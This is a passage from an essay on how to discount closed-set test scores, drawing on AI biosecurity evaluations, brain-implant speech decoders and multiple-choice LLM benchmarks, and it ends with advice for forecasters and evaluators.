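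Anthropic has a similar pair of thresholds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it considers a VCT score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 59% and Claude Opus 5 scored 55%. On an earlier implementation of the test, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5, 59% to 56%. All of these scores are far above the threshold, so passing it no longer distinguishes the models, and Anthropic doesn't consider the differences between the scores meaningful. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has crossed its lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons, and it "conservatively" treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it.

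For the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, Anthropic relies more on expert judgement. It asks whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists, and no expert who tested Mythos 5.1 rated it that highly. But experts can disagree. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's decision, also noted its dependence on such labour-intensive evaluations.

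### Precaution and its critics

A high proxy score does not prove that a model is dangerous. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models might help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that some would reach the company's "highest risk tier", but the tier was High, which is below Critical. The laboratory trial that summer found that models could do very well on virology questions without making much difference to what novices achieved in the laboratory. How much concern a high score should raise depends partly on how often harmless models score as high.

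The opposite mistake is to discount the scores so heavily that evaluators miss a real danger. Astra's 63.3% on the tacit-knowledge test is below the 80% threshold, but only because it declined to answer many of the 60 questions. The figures work out to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Without the refusals, the score is 38 out of 44, or 86%, and someone who got around the model's safety training might get answers to the refused questions too.

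The trial's result for novices is also weak evidence about trained people. In an exercise that Anthropic describes, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans by general biologists from those by plant-disease specialists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

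The case for precaution rests on how much worse the harm would be than the burden of safeguards. If safeguards would prevent the harm entirely, and the harm would be 100 times as bad as that burden, they are worth having whenever the chance of harm without them exceeds 1%. No existing study is strong enough to show with confidence that the chance is that low. Waiting for better evidence also gives models time to improve. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time it was published in February 2026. O'Brien and colleagues recount that Anthropic had already tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons.

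However, precaution also hinders legitimate research. Anthropic restricts access to some of Mythos 5.1's abilities in biology even though it judged that the model hadn't crossed the higher threshold. A saturated test may keep a restriction in place indefinitely if nobody can say what evidence would justify lifting it. OpenAI has at least named such evidence, saying that laboratory studies could change its classification.

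Other critics worry that the process is too weak. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model but wrote that its evaluation process was "breaking down" and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. Later, in *Claude Opus 5*, he accepted that a new model should inherit the thresholds its predecessors had passed, but objected that the tests of whether models could act dangerously on their own were now "fully saturated", which left Anthropic "going on vibes". He saw no sign of a fix.

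## How to discount a closed-vocabulary result

A reader who knows that a test was closed still has to decide how much to discount its score. The score is still informative, but taking it at face value repeats the mistake newspapers made in 1954. Working through seven steps gives a better estimate, and the early ones require little more than the paper itself.

### Restrictions, chance and missing input

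The first step is to restate the claim with its restrictions. "An implant decodes speech with 97% accuracy" becomes "a decoder got 97% of words right when one woman read aloud from a list of 50 sentences, all of which it had trained on". This step fails if the methods section is incomplete, for example if the paper gives the size of the vocabulary but doesn't mention that the test sentences were also in the training data.

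Next, correct for chance, which requires knowing how many options there were and how common each one was. The correction removes only lucky guesses.

The next step is to look for an input-removed baseline. If a system does as well on noise as on real input, its score is no evidence of the ability, and the remaining steps are unnecessary. If the baseline is lower than the score, the two together give a range for how much the system knows. Suppose a model scores 85% on MMLU-Pro, the ten-option exam on which Chandak and colleagues' classifier reached 41% from the options alone. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows about 83% of the answers. If it instead guesses using every clue the classifier found, the chance rate in the formula rises from 10% to 41%, and the estimate falls to about 75%.

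The true figure could be even lower, because the answer options also help a model that has read the question. For a brain decoder, a noise baseline also has to preserve the timing of the recordings.

### Set size

If the claim concerns a larger set of answers than the test had, the reader can adjust the score for set size or, in running text, for perplexity. Adjusting for set size requires scores at several sizes, or the rank of the right answer on every item. Zheng and colleagues' method doesn't suit most neural networks, and its forecasts become unreliable for much larger sets. Perplexities are comparable only between tests with similar speakers and recordings.

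### Coverage

Coverage is the share of real use that falls inside the closed set. A system that can't output anything else gets every other item wrong, so:

open accuracy ≈ coverage × accuracy inside the set

Suppose a decoder's vocabulary includes 85% of the words a patient says, counting each word as often as she says it. If the decoder gets 95% of those words right, it gets about 81% of all her words right.

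Coverage is much lower for whole sentences than for single words. If each word independently has an 85% chance of being in the vocabulary, the device can produce every word in only about 20% of ten-word sentences (0.85¹⁰).

The 20% estimate is usually too low because words aren't independent. Missing words cluster in sentences about unusual subjects. If half the patient's sentences are about daily care, with 95% of words covered, and half are about her old job, with 75% covered, average coverage is still 85%. But 60% of the first group and 6% of the second contain only words in the vocabulary, which is 33% of all sentences.

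A weaker effect works in the opposite direction. Almost every sentence mixes words like "the", which any vocabulary includes, with nouns and verbs that the vocabulary may lack. If five words in a ten-word sentence are always covered and each of the other five has a 70% chance of being covered, only 17% of such sentences will be fully covered.

Clustering seems to win in practice. In *Wall Street Journal* text, where sentences averaged about 23 words, a vocabulary that missed 1% of words left gaps in 17% of sentences. Independence would predict about 20%. Two or more gaps occurred in 3.6% of sentences, compared with a predicted 2%. (Some of the difference arises because sentences vary in length.)

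Multiplying by coverage can overestimate accuracy on single words. Hetherington (1995), in *New words*, found that a speech recogniser made about 1.5 word errors for every word outside its vocabulary, because it also got some neighbouring words wrong that it did know. At that rate, missing 15% of words would cause a word error rate (WER) of about 22%, even if the recogniser made no other mistakes. In one telephone weather service, 2% of words were outside the vocabulary, but they affected 13% of callers' requests. The WER was 51% for those requests and 10.4% for the others, though the affected callers were also more likely to break off mid-word or ask about something other than the weather.

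Measuring a vocabulary's coverage requires a sample of the language it will be used on. A list of the 40,000 most common words in the *Wall Street Journal* missed 1.1% of the words in other articles from that newspaper but 7% of those in the *New York Times*. Both are edited American newspapers, so a list drawn from either could miss far more of what a patient says at home.

The coverage step fails for systems that build their outputs from parts, as the system in *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* does with letters. It's also hard to apply to chatbots, because nobody has a list of everything people ask them to do, so any coverage figure for them rests on judgement.

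### Paired tests and trends

The best evidence is a paired open test, which gives the same system the same kind of items without the restriction. Willett and colleagues did this by testing their implant with vocabularies of both 50 and 125,000 words. For exams, answer matching serves the same purpose, although Chandak and colleagues note that grading models have only recently become good enough for it.

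When a sound paired test exists, its result should replace the estimates from the earlier steps. The result can still mislead if the open version adds a difficulty, such as writing a program, or if the answer key is wrong.

Finally, it helps to estimate what the system can do now separately from how fast such systems are improving. A decoder may be useless outside its list of sentences today and still use a method that will work on any sentence in five years. Evidence about the trend comes from how accuracy changes with more data, whether the system learns units that it can recombine, and how results change from year to year on the same test, since two scores from different tests don't show a trend.

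### What a pass is worth

The steps so far estimate a score. A related question is whether the system has the general ability at all, and the answer depends on how often systems with and without that ability would pass the test. Suppose a generally able system passes a closed test 95% of the time, and a narrow one, which relies on the restriction, passes 60% of the time. The likelihood ratios are:

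pass: 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6

failure: 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125

These numbers multiply the odds that the system is generally able. If a reader starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of one to four, a pass raises it to 28% and a failure lowers it to 3%. A pass raises the estimate only slightly because most narrow systems pass too.

Passing five independent closed tests would multiply the odds that a system is able rather than narrow by ten. But closed tests are rarely independent, because a narrow system that passes one will probably pass others like it. Passing a single open test that able systems pass 80% of the time and narrow ones 5% would multiply the odds by 16.

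The 60% is the least certain number here. One way to estimate it is to look at earlier systems that did badly on an open test and count how many had passed the closed one.

### When failures mislead

A failure is strong evidence only if able systems rarely fail. Suppose one test run in four has a fault that makes any system fail. An able system now passes 71% of the time and a narrow one 45%. A pass still multiplies the odds that the system is able by 1.6, because the fault reduces both pass rates by the same proportion. But a failure multiplies those odds by 0.52 instead of 0.125, so a reader who thought the system had a 20% chance of being able should lower that only to about 12%.

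Poor prompting is one such fault. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that results from a prompt that doesn't suit a model are weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one. It adds that formatting errors, refusals and badly configured servers can also lower scores. When Ran and colleagues gave multiple-choice problems to DeepSeek-V4-flash with reasoning switched on, the model often used up its output allowance before giving a letter. They excluded the run, but a less careful team might have published a very low score.

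Faulty answer keys have a similar effect. In the atmospheric-science problems, 19 of the 67 templates had faulty keys, so a system that computed everything correctly would have scored about 72%.

Trying many prompts can cause the opposite error if evaluators choose the prompt that does best on the same questions they use for their reported results. The network therefore recommends tuning prompts on one part of the test and reporting results only from another.

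### Two scores, two discounts

The table applies the steps to the 2020 sentence decoder, using only what was known that year, and to Gemini 3.1 Pro's multiple-choice score from 2026.

| | Sentence decoder, 2020 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 97% of words | 94.5% of problems |
| Restriction | 50 sentences, all in the training data | Four options, 67 problem templates |
| Corrected for chance | About 97% | 92.7% |
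| Input-removed baseline | About 0% of words | None reported |
| Coverage | Close to zero for ordinary speech | Unknown for scientific work |
| Paired open test | None | 61.9%, or 79.8% without the faulty keys |

The decoder's noise baseline shows that it was using brain activity. But picking one of 50 sentences takes at most 5.6 bits of information, while a nine-word sentence of ordinary conversation, at a perplexity of 100, carries about 60 bits. The test therefore required less than a tenth of the information that open speech would. The best earlier system had a WER of about 60% with about 100 words, and the new results did not show that the decoder would do better than that on new sentences. In 2020, it would have been fair to call its open-vocabulary accuracy unknown and probably poor.

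The trend looked better because training on other sentences had helped some participants, which suggested that the decoder was learning more than the list. Someone with a permanent implant could also supply far more data than the study's 40 minutes or less.

Later results fit both estimates. Implants first handled 125,000 words in 2023, and in 2024 *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reported 97.5% accuracy with a vocabulary of that size. A reader who took the 97% of 2020 as a measure of open speech would have been about four years early, while one who only multiplied it by coverage would have missed the progress. But the hopeful signs look more decisive in hindsight than they were.

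For Gemini, most of the discount comes from the paired test. But 61.9% is too low, because faulty keys account for about half of the gap between the two formats. On the 480 problems with sound keys, the model scored 96.5% with options and 79.8% without them. These problems come from only 48 templates, so the margin of error on the 79.8% is between 4 and 11 points, depending on how similar the results are within each template.

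The same model computed 96.0% of answers correctly on the benchmark that Ran and colleagues built from textbooks. That figure is probably too high for textbook problems in general. Gemini was one of three models used to check the reference answers, and the researchers generally required all three to agree, which would have removed many problems that Gemini got wrong. They also left out questions with open-ended answers, which are common in real scientific work. A reasonable restatement of the original 94.5% is "can compute the answer to roughly four in five textbook problems of this kind".

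### Why no single discount works

Without the options, Gemini's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, a factor of 0.65. Applying that factor to the 2020 decoder would give 63% of words right in open speech, which the paper gave no reason to expect. Applying the decoder's near-zero coverage to Gemini would be just as wrong, since Gemini can solve most of the problems without options. The discounts differ because the list of sentences supplied most of the decoder's text, while the options mainly helped Gemini with problems it had nearly solved or had solved wrongly.

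The discount also varies between similar systems. Moving to a 125,000-word vocabulary multiplied the error rate by 2.6 for Willett's participant. For the participant in the 2024 study, the rate at first rose 24-fold, from 0.4% to 9.8%, and was still about six times the original after more training.

Chatbots show similar variation. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares multiple-choice and free-answer accuracy on questions about the news. The average gap was 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-5 on the Arabic questions it was 32 points, though with about 25 questions per region, that is only eight answers. Subtracting the same number of points from every model's multiple-choice score would overrate the weaker models in this comparison and underrate the stronger ones.

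### Advice for forecasters

A forecasting question should include the restrictions that a headline would leave out. In early 2020, someone might have asked, "Will a brain implant decode speech with at least 95% accuracy by 2025?" The sentence decoder could have settled that question within months without decoding any new sentences. A better version would be: "Before 2025, will a published study report a WER of 10% or less for a person who can't speak intelligibly, using a vocabulary of at least 50,000 words and no test sentences from the training data?" The 2024 implant, with a WER of 2.5% and a vocabulary of 125,000 words, would have met the vocabulary and accuracy terms.

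Even the better question doesn't cover conversation, because researchers could still choose the sentences. A companion question could require that the user choose them, and could specify how to establish what the user meant. Asking questions in pairs, one closed and one open, also shows how much forecasters discount closed results. If they expect the closed target to be met in 2027 and the open one in 2032, they think removing the restriction will take another five years.

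The wording should also settle details that can change a result:

- which version of the test counts, and what happens if its developers correct the answer key
- how many attempts the system gets at each item, and whether it can use tools
- whether the answer options are visible
- who runs the test, and what counts as a failed run rather than a wrong answer

When a decision depends on an ability rather than a score, forecasters should estimate the two separately. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of reaching a target score, and there is a 40% chance that a model with that score can do the work unaided. The chance of both is 36%. Quoting 90% as the chance that AI can do the work would be a serious error, even if 90% were the right forecast for the score.

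### What evaluators should report

Evaluators can spare readers most of this work by putting a few more numbers beside the headline score:

- the size of the closed set, who chose it, and how much of it was in the training data
- chance level and an input-removed baseline
- accuracy on the same items without the restriction
- coverage, measured on a sample of real use
- the number of separate templates or sources, with a margin of error that allows for them
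- refusals, missing answers and the estimated share of faulty keys, each listed separately

The open version can use a random sample of the test. With 200 independent items, the margin of error is at most seven points, which is small enough to detect a gap like Gemini's. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can at least state the restriction in the same sentence as the score, so that a journalist who copies the sentence includes both.

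### Published guidance

The 2025 review by Bean and colleagues is the broadest survey of how well benchmark designers already do this. Of the 445 articles reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, the review's closest equivalent to a paired open test, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These percentages are approximate because agreement between two reviewers of the same article averaged 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at one of the main conferences.

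Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations based on their findings, with a checklist for each. Several overlap with the steps above, such as the advice that designers state what a test excludes, check how the answer format affects performance, and sample items that represent the whole task. Their example of poor sampling is a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use convenient numbers, so a good score wouldn't predict how a model handles awkward ones. They consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for that kind of mathematics, but want more clarity when people use it to draw conclusions about "logical reasoning".

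The checklist has no item for a chance level or an input-removed baseline, and no method for estimating open performance from a closed score. These omissions are understandable because the checklist is for designing better tests, whereas a reader usually has to interpret an existing one.

Government guidance has a similar gap. A guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. It does advise evaluators to check whether a benchmark covers the relevant tasks and whether its format matches the intended use, and it warns that automatic grading can push them towards whatever a machine can easily score.

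NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft voluntary guidance, released for comment in January 2026, that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. A companion NIST report uses statistical models to estimate "generalized accuracy", or accuracy on the wider population of questions that a benchmark's items represent, and tests the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. This gives more realistic margins of error for new questions of the same kind, but if every item in the benchmark has four options, the estimate still describes performance with four options.
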